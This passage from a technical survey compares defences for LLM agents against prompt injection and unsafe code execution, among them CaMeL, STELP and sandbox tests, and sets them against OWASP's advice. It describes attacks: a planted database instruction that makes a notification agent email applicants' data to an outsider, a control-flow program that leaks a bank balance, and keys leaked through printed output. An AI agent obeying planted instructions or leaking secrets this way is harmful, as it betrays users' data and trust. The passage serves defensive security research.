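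The `float` in the second line matters most for type confusion because it turns the quarantined model's answer into a number, which cannot carry code from the invoice. If the plan asked for text instead and passed it to a calculator that uses `eval`, planted code could still run, because the call to the calculator is part of the plan. A policy could block untrusted text from reaching that calculator. But CaMeL treats the user as trusted, so it offers little protection when the user types the code, and the calculator still needs its own parser.

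*SecureClaw* and three other works measured CaMeL or its costs. Most of the tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking and travel tasks while some of the data contains planted instructions.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which describes a rival to CaMeL, reports a full run of AgentDojo with an adapted copy of CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The adaptation may partly explain CaMeL's low score.

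*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where a central agent delegates work to specialised ones. The researchers, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, gave each agent its own CaMeL and turned the policies off, so the test covers only the fixed plan. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reduction was 13.4 points.

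Many of the failures occurred because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data. An agent without CaMeL can look at an unexpected result and try another tool, but CaMeL can follow only the branches already in its program. Tool descriptions also have to specify what each tool returns, because the model can't look at a result before deciding how to read it.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from GPT-4.1, where the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it fell from 24.6% to 0.4%. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the test probably understates what a defence has to withstand, as the comparison in *BrowseSafe++* suggests.

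Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks halves when the system's policy checks are turned on. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence.

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in the way CaMeL keeps track of secrets. The following program, adapted from a textbook example, reveals whether a bank balance exceeds 1,000:

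```python
poor = True
rich = True
if balance > 1000: poor = False
if poor: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

When the balance is high, CaMeL marks `poor` as secret because its new value depends on the balance. The next condition is then false, so the program never changes `rich`. CaMeL leaves `rich` marked as public, so the last line can send the email. In another leak, an attacker learns one bit of a secret from whether a policy blocked an attempt, and CaMeL's retry loop lets the attacker repeat this to learn more bits.

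Garby and colleagues built an alternative to CaMeL and used a computer to prove that its rules for tracking information are correct. On the banking tasks, it was as useful as CaMeL without policies, within the margin of error, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proof guarantees only that labels follow the data through the program, so developers still have to choose policies that suit their tools.

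### When a task needs free text

Some requests require an agent to act on text written by a third party. For example, if a user says "Do what the client asks in this email", the action depends on what the email says. CaMeL's privileged model cannot plan that action because it does not read the email. With restricted types, the developer must list the possible client requests in advance, and the agent cannot handle any others.

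Free text can also carry a planted instruction from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with three agents that all used CaMeL. A central agent fetched information about job applicants through a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The central agent put the summary in the same sentence as its instructions to the notification agent, so an instruction planted in the database became part of a trusted request. The notification agent then also emailed the applicants' information to an outsider.

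The hotel finder in Semantic Kernel had the same kind of fault, since it pasted a city name into a line of Python, and the repair is similar. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent one channel for instructions and another for named values, and their interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack in their benchmark succeeded against this version. Its average completion rate on the industrial tasks was a further 3.2 points lower than with a separate CaMeL for each agent.

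These designs keep text away from the models that choose actions, but the text may still reach a program that interprets it. An opaque variable that holds a meeting description is harmless in a calendar entry, but not in a template that a program runs as code.

### Tools that are meant to run code

A data-analysis tool may need loops, functions and libraries, so a small grammar won't cover all the code it has to run. A filter can remove obviously dangerous code, but isolation has to limit the damage from harmful code that gets past the filter.

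*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) extends the allow-list approach to a large part of Python. STELP parses a program, compares its syntax tree with a list of permitted node types, and then runs it node by node with a separate function for each type. It calls external tools through a separate service with time limits. The configuration in the safety test permitted loops, functions, attributes, 25 built-in functions and eight standard modules, including `math` and `random`. It also stopped any program that ran longer than 200 milliseconds and any loop that exceeded 100,000 iterations.

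The test of STELP used 164 short, harmless programs from a standard benchmark. A language model inserted faults into copies of them, and people removed the unusable results, leaving 470 unsafe programs. STELP blocked all 470 and allowed 98.1% of the harmless programs. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta that searches code for known bad patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the harmless ones.

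The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Shinde and colleagues tuned STELP on the programs they tested it with, allowing only the permissions that the harmless ones needed. The unsafe programs were not attempts to defeat STELP, and 311 of the 470 blocks were for calls to functions outside the list. Another 30 programs stopped with errors named after ordinary faults, such as a missing key or a division by zero, so STELP may not have recognised anything dangerous in them.

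The configuration also permits attribute access, which the attack on LoLLMs exploited. Shinde and colleagues do not report testing attacks of this kind. Their unsafe set includes 36 programs labelled "type confusion", but the label has MITRE's older meaning of using a value as an incompatible type.

STELP can also block a program too late. In one of the paper's examples, a program searches Wikipedia, adds something to a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP blocks it at the last step, after the database has changed. Checking every call before running any of them would prevent this in simple programs, but in others the name of a function depends on an earlier result, so not every call can be checked in advance.

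STELP is fast enough for most uses. On 262 sample programs, it added a median of 0.19 milliseconds to Python's running time and a maximum of 520 milliseconds.

With isolation, what a program can reach matters more than how it is written. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 tests that a developer can run inside a sandbox to check what a program there can reach. Nineteen look for information about the system and its files, 17 try to change files or permissions, and 15 try to communicate outside the sandbox or do damage, for example by filling the disk.

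The tests ran on Dyff, a platform for evaluating AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code without administrator rights in a container, a separated environment on a shared machine. It blocks nearly all network traffic and limits time and resources. It also uses gVisor, a layer between the code and the operating system that handles most of the code's requests itself.

In the tests, Dyff blocked every attempt to communicate with the outside and every dangerous operation. But the code could read environment variables that contained keys and network addresses, and the developers reviewed whether it needed them. On a researcher's laptop without these protections, every attempt to communicate with the outside or shut down the machine succeeded.

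Some of the denials are inferences, because Rabin and colleagues often checked whether an action would be possible instead of performing it, to avoid causing damage. For example, they judged that code could not flood a website because it had no network access. The suite also tests for bad settings and does not try to exploit unknown flaws in gVisor itself, so a sandbox that passes all 51 tests could still have such a flaw.

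The exposed keys show why blocking the network is not enough. A code tool must return its output, usually to the model, which may repeat it to the user or pass it to another tool. Code that prints an access key can therefore leak it without opening a connection. The safest solution is to keep secrets out of the sandbox. Any function that moves files out of the sandbox needs similar care, as Semantic Kernel's download function showed.

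### How OWASP's advice compares

OWASP's *LLM07*, the 2023 entry on insecure plugin design, warns about tools that take all their input in one text field and tools that accept raw SQL or program statements. It recommends strict, separate parameters with type and range checks or, where that is impossible, a second layer that parses the request into typed calls.

The evidence supports this advice if "type" means something a program can enforce, such as a number or an item on a list. If a calculator takes a string, a type check won't stop code, because code is also a string. Range checks are useful for powers and loops, where valid arithmetic can still use up a computer's memory or processing time.

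OWASP gives weaker advice on free text, telling developers to inspect it carefully for calls to potentially harmful methods. This suggests searching for known dangers, and the filters in NumExpr, Langroid and Semantic Kernel all failed because their developers had missed some dangers. Allowing only listed operations would be safer, provided that somebody examines what each one can do.

The 2025 edition of OWASP's list has no separate entry for plugins. Its entry on improper output handling recommends treating the model like any other user, validating its responses before they reach back-end functions and using parameterised database queries. This advice is closer to the cause of type confusion, since it applies whether the model was attacked, made a mistake or did what its user asked. But it doesn't explain how to validate a mathematical expression.

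The 2023 entry also recommends giving tools as few privileges as possible and asking users to confirm sensitive actions. Limiting privileges helps even when every other check fails, as the tests on Dyff and the laptop show. Confirmation is less reliable, because few users could recognise an escape expression in a calculator's argument. Willison also warns that people who have to approve too many actions start to approve everything.
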